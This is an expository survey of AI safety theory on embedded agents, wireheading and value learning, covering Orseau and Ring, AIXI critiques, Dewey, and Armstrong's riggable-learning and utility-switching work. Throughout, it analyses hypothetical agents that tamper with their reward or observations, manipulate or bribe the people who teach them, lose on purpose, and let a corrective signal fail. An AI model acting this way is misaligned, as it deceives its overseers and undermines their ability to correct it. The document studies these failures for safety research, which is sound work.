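*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* starts from two older definitions. Shane Legg, in 2008, measured the intelligence of a policy $\pi$ by the reward it would collect over all computable environments, with simple environments counting most:

$$V(\pi,h)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid h)\sum_{o}\xi(o\mid ha)\,\big[\,r+V(\pi,hao)\,\big]$$

$\pi(a \mid h)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ after history $h$. AIXI has the highest possible score, but the score does not depend on computing time. Orseau and Ring point out that an actual agent built to this definition would compute forever and never act.

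Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality*, from 1995, considers only the policies $\Pi^M$ that a given machine $M$ can run. If the program hasn't chosen an action when its time is up, the machine takes a default action. The best agent is the program that scores highest on that machine:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi^M} V(\pi)$$

Orseau and Ring combine the two. They replace the reward with a general utility function, limit the agent to a fixed amount of time and memory, and let each policy choose its successor. At this stage, the environment can't modify the agent.

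They then move the agent's code and memory into the environment, which they call space embedding. The current policy $\pi_t$ proposes new contents $\pi'$ for the agent's storage, and the environment returns the actual contents $\pi_{t+1}$, which may be different:

$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{\pi'}\pi_t(\pi')\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h\pi')\,\big[\,\gamma_t\,u(h')+V(\pi_{t+1},h')\,\big],\qquad h'=h\pi'\pi_{t+1}$$

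The equation has no separate actions and observations, because both can pass through storage. The robot drives by writing a command into its storage for the environment to read, and it sees because the environment writes a camera image there. An outside oracle still runs the code instantly, so the time limit does not apply at this stage.

A space-embedded agent can in principle predict that its programmers will give it new sensors or better code. Orseau and Ring note that neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine, as defined, can make such predictions.

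Space embedding also means that no reinforcement learner is best in every environment, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that gives that agent a reward of 0 at every step and every other agent a reward of 1. In Hutter's model, two agents that act alike get the same rewards, because the environment has access only to their actions. A space-embedded agent's environment also has access to its code, so it can give different rewards to two agents that behave identically. The agent can't avoid the zero rewards by rewriting itself, because the environment can base them on the code the agent had at the first step.

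Designers can therefore only look for the agent with the best average performance over the environments they consider likely. An environment that singles out one agent has to contain a description of that agent, so a prior that favours short programs gives that environment little weight if the agent is complicated.

### Letting the environment do the computing

The last step removes the oracle. The environment now runs the agent's code as well, so the factor $\pi_t(\pi')$ in the equation above becomes another probability supplied by the environment. Both sums then describe what the environment does, and Orseau and Ring merge them into one:

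$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\,\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\,\big]$$

Here $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence of all the agent's states before step $t$, and $\pi_{1:t}$ includes step $t$. The second line only averages over what the environment may do next. The first line contains the one remaining choice, the initial program $\pi_1$, which can be at most $\tilde l$ bits long. Without this limit, the best program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, so the agent may grow later if the environment has room. The definition needs no time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets.

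The people who write $\pi_1$ make the only real choice. Orseau and Ring add that these people are also part of the environment, and that the equation "precisely represents the goal" of anyone trying to build an artificial general intelligence.

### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The agent is whatever pattern its designers put in a small square of the grid. Its utility is 1 as long as some critical part of the pattern, its "heart", stays intact, and 0 otherwise.

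Suppose the heart is a two-by-two block of live cells at the centre of the square. Each cell has three live neighbours and no dead cell nearby has more than two, so the block lasts forever if nothing touches it. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can break up the block if they hit it.

Suppose the designers weight 1,000 steps equally ($\gamma_t = 1/1000$) and believe that with probability 0.5 a glider will arrive from the north-west and destroy an unprotected heart at step 100. A bare block is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The designers could add an "eater", a pattern of seven live cells that can absorb a glider and repair itself. With an eater in the right place, the heart survives whether or not the glider arrives, and the pattern is worth 1. The eater fits in a square of 20 by 20 cells, but not in one of 4 by 4.

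If gliders could come from anywhere, the best pattern might have to detect them and move the heart out of the way. Orseau and Ring expect that an agent with enough cells may need to learn about its surroundings and respond intelligently. Its cells could drift away from the original square or mix with others, until no clear line separated the agent from the rest of the grid.

The block with its eater contains nothing that represents the goal of keeping the heart intact. The utility function exists only in the equation that the designers use to compare patterns. Orseau and Ring state that the best program need not represent its utility function in any way.

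An agent computed by its environment may have no internal measure of success to tamper with, which complicates the question of whether it would wirehead. As with Omohundro's chess robot, the answer depends on what the utility function is defined over. If it is defined over a number in the agent's own memory, the best initial program writes the highest possible number there and protects it. Embedding the agent requires its designers to specify which part of the world they care about, but it doesn't prevent wireheading.

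### What the definition leaves out

The equation defines the best program but doesn't provide a way to find it. There are more than $10^{300}$ programs of 1,000 bits, and to evaluate each one the designers would have to work out what the universe would do with it. They would also need $\rho$, a model of the universe, and Orseau and Ring concede that "we greatly lack insight" into it. If $\rho$ were wrong and the glider actually came from the south-east, the eater would be on the wrong side.

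In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) grant that the definition seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. I agree. AIXI's definition specifies how to turn a history into a prediction and a prediction into an action, whereas the space-time equation would select anything that scored highest, even a rock, without specifying how it predicts or acts.

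### AIXI as a mind outside the world

Other researchers kept AIXI's method of choosing actions and asked what goes wrong when a physical machine uses it. The usual complaint is that AIXI resembles Descartes' picture of a mind separate from the body. According to LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI*, only "sensory bits and action bits" pass between AIXI and the worlds it considers, whereas a real machine is a physical object that its surroundings can affect in other ways.

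For example, suppose the cleaning robot can earn a reward of 0.6 per step for 100 steps by driving through a puddle, or for 95 steps by going around it. Half the time, the water scrambles its code and it earns nothing more. Driving through is therefore worth 30 on average, and going around is worth 57. If the robot assumes that it will keep choosing the best action even if its code is scrambled, it values driving through at 60 and does so. AIXI can come close to representing the danger, as a world in which the wheels stop responding to its commands after the puddle. But it needs evidence for this, and it can't learn from an accident that scrambles its own code.

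Bensinger (2014) argued in *The Problem with AIXI* that the fault lies in AIXI's prior and that no amount of data or computing power would correct it. In his view, AIXI's hypotheses are all about what causes its inputs, so none directly describes a world that continues without it. Even a program that halts describes the end of everything, not just of AIXI.

Readers of Bensinger's post proposed ways in which AIXI might still learn about its own death. One suggested running a single agent on several machines in different places, so that it could no longer observe or act wherever a machine was destroyed. Another suggested putting several agents in a room and letting each see what happened to another agent's inputs when an anvil fell on that agent. A third reader objected that destroying one agent doesn't end another's inputs, so the survivor would just receive one more observation. Bensinger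 conceded that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI eventually arrives at a concept of death.

Martin and colleagues later showed that AIXI values death exactly like a permanent reward of 0, which settles part of this dispute. A reward maximizer doesn't need to distinguish its own death from the end of the world, because it gets no more reward in either case, but an agent that cared about the floor after its death would. The puddle is a different problem from death, because the robot keeps receiving observations but can no longer choose well.

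### Trusting a successor

In Orseau and Ring's framework, unlike AIXI's, an agent's future versions are just another part of the environment, so the agent has to satisfy itself that they will behave well. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies how an agent that relies on proofs could do this.

Their agent has a safe default action and a component that suggests better ones. It doesn't trust this component, so it accepts a suggestion only with a proof, in some formal theory $T$, that the suggested action has at least as much expected utility as the default. Now suppose the suggestion is to switch to a faster successor of the same design. People would reason that the successor also acts only on proofs, and that what it proves is true. To reason in the same way, the agent needs a principle for every statement $\varphi$:

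$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \varphi, \text{ then } \varphi \text{ is true}$$

This principle, applied to the statement 0 = 1, implies that $T$ never proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove that about itself. An agent without the principle can't approve the switch in this way, even though the switch is obviously safe. This is the "Löbian obstacle", named after a related theorem by Martin Löb.

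Adding the principle as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent. It also leads to bad decisions, a problem that doesn't depend on the details of formal logic. Suppose the agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed anyway, so it is fine to wait. Each later version reasons the same way, and no version ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the "procrastination paradox".

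They describe two partial solutions. In the first, the agent starts with a strong theory and switches to a weaker one at each rewrite, but an agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. The second uses an infinite sequence of theories in which each one proves the next sound, but only for certain statements, for example that the AI doesn't destroy the world at any step. Under suitable discounting, this allows the agent to keep rewriting itself indefinitely. The Gödel machine also runs into the Löbian obstacle.

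Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent keeps its goal, assuming it can work out how good its successor's choices will be. An agent that accepts only proofs may be unable to do this, even when its successor is an exact copy.

### Reasoning about one's own actions

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey these problems through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he can affect only through the controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can change herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but there is no comparable theory of agents like Emmy.

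An agent stored in its environment is smaller than that environment, which undermines much of the mathematics of universal agents. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* states that "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent, so the true environment is missing from the agent's list of candidates. The earlier limit on prediction errors therefore doesn't apply, because it depended on the true program being on the list and never dropping out.

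Emmy can also go wrong when she reasons about her own choices. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent can take 5 dollars or 10 dollars and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code, which searches for a proof of how much money each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that taking 5 pays more, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10.

If the agent proved the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0", it would take 5. Both halves of the statement would then be true, the second because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove that a proof of a statement would make the statement true can also prove the statement. With enough time to search, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the 5 dollars.

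More thinking doesn't help, because a long search produces the mistake. AIXI avoids the problem because it treats its action as an input from outside the world and so never proves anything about which action it will take.

### Recent embedded versions of AIXI

The simplest way to put AIXI's actions into its world is to predict them with the same programs that predict its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. They say researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

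They prove that joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment, which returns the agent's last action, 0 or 1, as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably certain of the reward, and the probability it gives to the true sequence of rewards falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI learns this environment easily. Joint AIXI can fail because no program on its list can generate these actions, and its attempts to explain them spoil its predictions of the rewards.

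If joint AIXI rescales its probabilities to add up to 1, it learns to predict every deterministic environment, whatever actions are taken. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to noisy environments. Their negative result also assumes that an adversary picks the actions. The agent might never choose those actions itself, so it remains an open question whether it would do well in ordinary environments.

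They think more highly of an approach based on *reflective oracles*, which answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. With such an oracle, a version of AIXI can include worlds containing agents like itself among those it considers possible. A known procedure approximates the oracle better and better over time. But the resulting agent still has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat an opportunity to make itself smarter. Self-AIXI, from 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead.

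*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on both ideas. Its agent considers whole universes that contain the agent itself, and predicts its own actions along with its observations. What it learns about itself can then be evidence about others. When it can either cooperate with or betray an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice. It therefore cooperates, because mutual cooperation gives a higher reward than mutual betrayal. A conventional agent would treat the copy's choice as fixed and betray it.

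Meulemans and colleagues show that a prior favouring short programs is enough to produce this kind of reasoning, because a universe with similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with dissimilar ones. Their main results are about prediction and cooperation, not tampering, and an agent that predicts its own actions perfectly could still have the goal of maximising the number in its reward channel.

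### Experiments with partly embedded agents

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, took a more practical approach. They kept the agent's planner outside the world and put some of its other parts inside, where its actions could change them. They list six parts that such an agent might tamper with:

| Part | What a cleaning robot might do | When it has a reason to |
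|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Overwrite the stored reward | However its reward is calculated |
| Reward function | Make every state of the floor earn the maximum | However its reward is calculated |
| Observation | Replace the camera image | If its reward depends on what it observes |
| Observation function | Rewire the camera to show a clean floor in every state | If its reward depends on what it observes |
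| Belief | Edit its stored belief about the floor | If its reward depends on what it believes |
| Belief update | Treat every image as evidence of a clean floor | If its reward depends on what it believes |

They tested the first four in AIXIjs, the maze software from the earlier sensor-tampering demonstration, using mazes 7 to 20 tiles wide. A blue tile in each maze changed one part of the agent. In one version, the agent from then on observed gold all around it, wherever it went. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile, while weaker planners sometimes missed it.

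The results agree with the theory, but as in the earlier demonstration, the agent didn't have to discover the tile. Nothing in the maze could damage its planner either. Majha and colleagues report no experiments on beliefs, so the last two rows of the table remain predictions.

Majha and colleagues also propose a behavioural definition of wireheading. A partly embedded agent is "wirehead-vulnerable" if its policies differ from those of an agent that can act only on the outside world. They acknowledge that this definition may include some desirable changes, such as an agent improving the way it collects data. For example, a robot that wiped dirt off its camera lens could count as wireheading.

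## Observation-utility maximizers and value learners

A reinforcement learner still aims to collect reward after its code and memory become part of its environment. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey proposed changing that goal. The paper starts from the statistician I. J. Good's theory that very intelligent machines would repeatedly improve themselves in an "intelligence explosion". How well human values fared afterwards would depend on the machines' goals, so Dewey examined which goals designers can give an agent.

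### Reward as the goal

In reinforcement learning, designers attach rewards to a task. For example, a person might press a reward button whenever the agent wins a game of chess. Let $h$ be the history so far, $h_m$ a complete history that runs to some final step $m$, and $P(h_m \mid ha)$ the probability of that complete history if the agent now takes action $a$. At step $k$, the agent chooses

$$\arg\max_{a} \sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid ha)\,(r_k + \dots + r_m)$$

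This formula does not refer to chess. If the agent finds a way to press the button itself, the formula ranks pressing it above playing because pressing yields more reward, just as it ranked winning above losing. Chess matters to the agent only as long as it is the best source of reward, even if the designers say that chess is the goal.

Dewey concluded that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this goal will often conflict with people's goals. In an online exchange about his draft, he added, much as Hutter had in 2003, that a reward maximizer may manipulate whoever rewards it. Such manipulation goes beyond the delusion box, because an agent can threaten the person who rewards it without altering its own inputs.

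### A utility function that takes in the actions

Dewey's first alternative is the observation-utility maximizer. It replaces the sum of rewards with a fixed utility function $U$:

$$\arg\max_{a} \sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid ha)\,U(h_m)$$

The designers write $U$ in advance, and the agent uses it to score every future it considers. The agent doesn't receive this score as an input, so it has no reward signal to overwrite. Like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, it also has no reason to replace $U$ with a function that is easier to maximize.

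This seems to conflict with the result about the goal-seeker, which also applies a fixed function to its history and yet uses the delusion box. The two functions take in different things. The goal-seeker's utility, as Ring and Orseau define it, depends on the observations only, and the program for the box is part of the action. Dewey's $U$ takes in the actions as well. Suppose a cleaning robot can produce the same images in two ways:

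| What the robot does | What it observes | Goal-seeker's utility | A possible $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeps and leaves the box alone | A clean floor | 1 | 1 |
| Idles and has the box output a picture of a clean floor | A clean floor | 1 | 0 |

The goal-seeker's utility function receives the same input from both histories, so the agent can't prefer the first to the second. An observation-utility maximizer can prefer the first if its designer defined $U$ to assign the second a lower value.

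In Ring and Orseau's model, the program for the delusion box is a separate part of the action, so $U$ could return 0 whenever that program is anything other than the identity function. This rule would also forbid a harmless filter that sharpens the image. A more careful rule would have to judge what each program does, and would be hard to write.

A real robot would hang a photograph in front of its camera with the same arm it uses for dusting, and the same motor commands might hang a photograph in one room and wipe a shelf in another. $U$ receives only a list of commands and images, so its designer has to specify how to infer from them what happened in the room. The robot might also ask a visitor to hang the photograph, and the request would then be the only suspicious action in the history.

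The author can't score the histories one by one either, because with 10 possible actions and 10 possible observations per step, there are $100^{50}$, or $10^{100}$, histories of 50 steps. $U$ has to be a general rule that gives sensible scores even to histories its author never imagined.

One reader of the draft raised this problem in 2011, pointing out that an agent which calculates utility from its observations might put a video screen in front of its own cameras. Including the actions makes it possible to penalize this but doesn't supply the penalty. (Hibbard's approach, the subject of the next section, computes utility from an inferred state of the world instead.)

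### Can every agent be written this way?

In his draft, Dewey claimed that any agent can be written as an observation-utility maximizer. For an agent $A$ that follows a definite rule, let $U(h_m)$ be 1 if every action in the history is the one $A$ would have taken, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes $U$ behaves exactly as $A$ does.

The claim set off a long argument online. One critic called the result a "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. To find the best action, the maximizer has to work out what $A$ would do. It then labels that action with utility 1 and takes it, so the label doesn't affect the decision. A defender replied that the resulting agent still assigns utilities and picks the highest, which is all the claim requires.

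Another critic offered a counterexample. Suppose an agent takes A when offered A or B, B when offered B or C, and C when offered C or A. No utilities for A, B and C fit these choices, because A would have to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. But a utility function over histories also takes the offer as an input. When the offer is A or B, it can assign 1 to taking A and 0 to taking B, and it can treat the other offers similarly. The critic had anticipated this reply and objected that such a function just contains the agent's decision procedure.

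Dewey's claim is correct as mathematics, but it doesn't explain why an agent acts as it does. It is also awkward for his proposal, because if $U$ adds up the rewards in the history, the observation-utility maximizer is a reinforcement learner and will use the delusion box. The form of the agent excludes nothing, so any protection comes from the $U$ that the designers choose. According to the draft, observation-utility maximizers have no characteristic behaviour like the one Dewey had found in reward maximizers, because the class includes every agent. One reader noticed that a later version of the paper left the construction out.

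Other critics argued the reverse, that every observation-utility maximizer is a reward maximizer. Hibbard suggested giving the whole utility as a single reward at the final step, with rewards of 0 before that. Dewey answered that rewards are part of the observation and come from the environment, so an agent that calculates its own utility from a formula isn't a reward maximizer.

Curt Welch, who had replied to Tyler's post about the draft, objected that any real machine of this kind must contain hardware that calculates expected value. One could then see it as two machines, one that calculates and another that acts to maximize the result. Dewey answered that the agent uses its current $U$ to compare futures, including those in which someone has rigged the calculator, and doesn't try to make the calculated number large.

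This answer holds for an agent that follows Dewey's formula, but it doesn't show how to build one. During the exchange, Dewey conceded that his account of wireheading had been unconvincing. After the conference, he reported that most attendees had understood the argument against reward, but that almost none thought the problem was urgent.

### Learning the utility function

Nobody knows how to write down a $U$ that captures everything people care about. Dewey's second alternative, the value learner, therefore starts out uncertain which utility function is right and treats its history as evidence:

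$$\arg\max_{a} \sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid ha) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h_m)\,U(h_m)$$

The designers have to supply $P(U \mid h_m)$ instead of $U$. This function gives the probability that each utility function is the right one, given a history. In Dewey's words, the designers have to give the agent "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function". One reader complained that the paper left both probability functions unspecified, which makes it easy to hide a problem inside them.

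Suppose a drone has to deliver a parcel to its owner's home or office. The owner wants it at one of the two, each with probability 0.5, and the drone can ask which. Delivery to the right place is worth 1 if that is the home and 0.6 if it is the office, where parcels often get lost at reception. Delivery to the wrong place is worth 0.

Flying home without asking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and flying to the office without asking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the drone asks first, it will fly to the right place either way, so asking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the value learner therefore asks.

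This depends on $P(U \mid h_m)$ using the complete history, so that the agent judges each future by what it will have learned by then. If the drone judged every future by its present uncertainty, a trip to the home would be worth 0.5 and a trip to the office 0.3, whatever the owner had answered. Asking leads to each trip half the time, so it would be worth only 0.4, and the drone would fly home without asking. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* makes the same point with a drone that delivers sandwiches.

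At first sight, this reverses an earlier result. Everitt and colleagues found that an agent keeps its goal if it judges the future by its present utility function, whereas the value learner judges it by what it will believe later. But the inner sum of Dewey's formula is itself a fixed function of the history:

$$U^*(h_m) = \sum_{U} P(U \mid h_m)\,U(h_m)$$

A value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximizer with the utility function $U^*$. Its learning rule is part of its goal, so the agent has the same reason to protect that rule as any other agent has to protect its goal. It can change its beliefs about the owner's wishes without changing $U^*$.

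According to the forum post, this structure may not hold when the agent is approximated. Dewey's agent plans all the way to the final step, which no real planner can do. An agent that plans only $N$ steps ahead at each step has reason to make its successor plan only $N-1$ steps ahead, so that both care about the same stretch of the future.

### Steering the evidence

The main objection to value learners is that they can influence what they learn. Suppose the drone can send itself a message saying "home". If $P(U \mid h_m)$ counts every message in the inbox as evidence, the drone becomes certain that home is right, flies there and scores 1.

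| Plan | Value if a forged message counts as evidence | Value if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fly home without asking | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask, then deliver accordingly | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Forge "home", then fly home | 1 | 0.5 |

The history contains the drone's actions, so a good rule can detect the forgery and ignore it. Forging then leaves the drone exactly as uncertain as before, so asking is the best plan. The cleaning robot's utility function needed the same kind of information to assign lower utility to using the delusion box.

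Forgery is an easy case, because an agent can influence a person's answer in many ways without forging it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists several, including choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, using ambiguous words, asking leading questions, and offering bribes.

Suppose the drone can phrase its question so that the owner answers "home" with probability 0.9, whatever the owner wants. If the rule treats every answer as true, the leading question is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, more than the honest one. If the rule accounts for the effect of the phrasing, it gives the answer no weight, and the drone is back at 0.5. The designers would need a rule that makes this correction for every phrasing.

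Armstrong illustrates the problem with an agent that can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and is unsure whether it should value cake or death (a dilemma from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard). In the "naive" version, the agent judges its future choices by its present values. Asking is then worth 1 and causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The same mistake kept the drone from asking. If the agent instead judges each future by the values that are correct in that future, asking is worth 2, according to the calculation in the forum post *cake or death*.

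This correction doesn't fix the "sophisticated" version, in which the agent already knows that people would tell it to value cake, but its learning rule responds only to answers people have actually given. The agent avoids asking because it knows the answer would lead it to make one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays undecided and causes three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

Armstrong's remedy is a law he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function $U$ and every action $a$, the expected future probability that $U$ is correct must equal its present probability:

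$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(U \text{ is correct}) \mid a\big] = P(U \text{ is correct})$$

An honest question satisfies this law, because after asking, the drone gives "home" a probability of 1 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages 0.5. A forged message that counts as evidence violates the law by moving the average to 1. The law also deals with the sophisticated version, because an agent that knows what people would say has to adopt their answer now. According to another forum post, *value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, such an agent has no incentive to manipulate anyone.

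But Armstrong found that the law is too weak for statements that mix facts and values. Suppose the agent will be able to make three of one thing, cakes or deaths, but only one of the other, and doesn't yet know which is the easy one. It expects to hear from a reliable source that "the moral value is the hard one". Before hearing this, it plans to make three of the easy thing, with an expected utility of 1.5. Afterwards it will make one of the hard thing, with an expected utility of 1, so it would prefer not to hear. The probabilities that cake and death are the right value each remain 0.5 on average, so the agent still satisfies the law as stated. Armstrong therefore requires the law to hold given any fact as well, such as "cake is easy". He admits that this stronger condition might be too strict to be useful, and that he doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies it.

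He also objects that Dewey's formula conditions on the history, so it can't distinguish between two worlds that look the same to the agent, even if a different utility function is correct in each. Dewey's later note *value loading* treats utility functions as correct or incorrect in a possible world. A commenter objected that this version resembles evidential decision theory, which values an action partly for what it would be a sign of. If a terrible disease left people unable to punch themselves in the face, an agent following that theory would want to punch itself as evidence that it was healthy. Such a value learner might likewise take an action because it was a sign that a convenient utility function was correct.

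### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and a colleague turned these concerns into definitions and theorems in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). Their reward functions assign a number to a complete history, so they are utility functions in the sense used here.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change, on average, which utility function it will end up with. Formally, the expected utility function

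$$\sum_{h_m} P(h_m \mid h, \pi) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h_m)\,U$$

has to be the same for every policy $\pi$, starting from any history $h$. Otherwise the process is *riggable*. A drone that counts forged messages has a riggable process, because it can raise the expected weight of "home" from 0.5 to 1.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment determines how likely each utility function is to be right, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment. With $q$ standing for an environment, as before, this means that some distribution $P(U \mid q)$ satisfies

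$$P(U \mid h_m) = \sum_{q} P(U \mid q)\,P(q \mid h_m)$$

The drone that ignores forgeries has such a process. What the owner wants is a fact about the world, and the drone learns nothing about that fact by writing a message to itself. In this framework, only the observation that follows an agent's action can be evidence about the environment, not the action itself. This also answers the objection about the punch.

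Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Suppose the owner lives far away, and asking in person lowers the value of the drone's plan by 0.05. A neighbour nearby doesn't know what the owner wants but will guess, saying "home" or "office" with equal probability. If the rule accepts the neighbour's answer, asking the neighbour is worth 0.8 to the drone and asking the owner is worth 0.75. The average weight on "home" is 0.5 in both cases, so the process is unriggable. Yet the drone asks the neighbour and delivers to the wrong place half the time, so its plan is worth only 0.4 by the owner's real wishes.

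Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which the agent reverses its goal. A coin toss determines whether the agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and its goal is normally for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that it plays white but wants black to win, or the reverse. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

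Riggable processes can lead to stranger behaviour. In the main example of the 2020 paper, a child will become whatever a parent recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 by the banker's utility function, and being a doctor is worth 1 by the doctor's. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". If asking the mother costs 1 point by both functions, the child still asks her, even though asking her is worse by either function taken alone. The child does so because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that every riggable process would lead to it under some relabelling of its utility functions.

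They also prove a partial converse to the rule that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable. For any unriggable process, given a large enough set of environments, there is an uninfluenceable process that leads to the same optimal behaviour. This applies to the chess example, so under some uninfluenceable process, the optimal behaviour is to arrange to lose on purpose. An uninfluenceable process guarantees that the agent treats its utility function as a fact to discover, but the designers still have to specify the right fact.

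A later online comment made a related objection. If the utility function is certain from the start and counts how often the human teacher smiles, the agent can't influence which function it learns, so the process passes the test. But the agent still has an incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. The objection is correct. The 2020 definitions cover tampering with the choice of a utility function, but not the separate problem of tampering with what the function measures.

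### Asking what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They compare three instructions to an agent. The first is to maximize whatever reward someone wrote down an hour ago and sealed in an envelope, which is safe because the agent can't change the past. The second is to maximize whatever reward is written in an hour's time, which the agent can write itself. The third is to maximize the reward that someone *would have* written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but what it writes gives it no information about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

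In general, the designers pick a default policy, and the right utility function is the one the agent would have learned by following that policy. For the drone, the default might be to ask the owner one plain question. The drone may then gather evidence in any way, but all of that evidence is about how the owner would have answered the question.

*Value learners & wireheading* suggests a similar idea, an agent that predicts its future lessons with a model that leaves out its own influence on them. The post calls this "a sort of weird doublethink". It also proposes testing any design by asking whether the agent would press a magic button that rewrites people's brains.

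Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual method on a 4-by-3 grid. Money lies one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The money is worth 10 to a banker and the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. A standard agent gives each career a weight of one half until it asks a parent, then accepts the first answer it gets. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to visit the mother, so it aims for whichever career she would name. The experimenters trained both agents 1,000 times in each setting with Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They treated the mother's answer as correct.

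| What the agent knows about the answers | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its real score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother would say "banker", the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
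| The parents agree, but on an unknown career | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes four steps asking a question whose answer it already knows, because only a spoken answer counts. The second row is the sophisticated cake-or-death problem, in which the agent avoids asking a question because the answer would lower its expected utility. In the third row, the father takes the role of the neighbour. The process in the fourth row is already uninfluenceable, so the counterfactual method doesn't change it.

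The experiment confirms that the definitions identify the failures they were meant to, though in a world of twelve squares where "asking" means stepping onto a particular tile. Outside such a world, someone has to define "asking" and "parent" for the agent, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. The counterfactual agent also has to predict an answer that nobody may ever give. This is easy when the mother is two squares away, but hard when the agent must predict what people would have wanted in a world without it.

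Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". To make the process uninfluenceable, the designers have to settle in advance what counts as evidence. If they get this wrong, the agent will treat their later corrections like forged messages.

Armstrong's 2015 paper describes another design for people who want to be able to change the agent's goal later. The agent has one utility function, $u$, and switches to another, $v$, when it receives a signal. To keep it from inviting or blocking the signal, the designers add a compensation at the moment of the switch. From then on, its utility is

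$$v - \mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{switch}] + \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{no switch}]$$

Suppose the drone is flying home with an expected utility of 1, and a message from its owner switches it to the office, where it expects 0.6. Its utility after the switch is 0.6 − 0.6 + 1 = 1, the same as if the message had never arrived, so the drone has no reason to jam its radio or trick the owner into sending a different message. Armstrong proves that such an agent pursues $u$ fully before the switch and $v$ fully after it.

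The drone also has no reason to keep its radio working. It might let the radio break, or build a second drone without one. Until the switch, it gives no weight to anything it will value afterwards. It would burn all its spare fuel to get the parcel home slightly more reliably, even if it knew the owner was about to redirect it to the office.

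## Utility computed from a model of the world

In Dewey's proposal, designers must build into the utility function a way to infer what happened in the world. Hibbard made that inference a separate step. His agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes its utility from the state of the modelled world.

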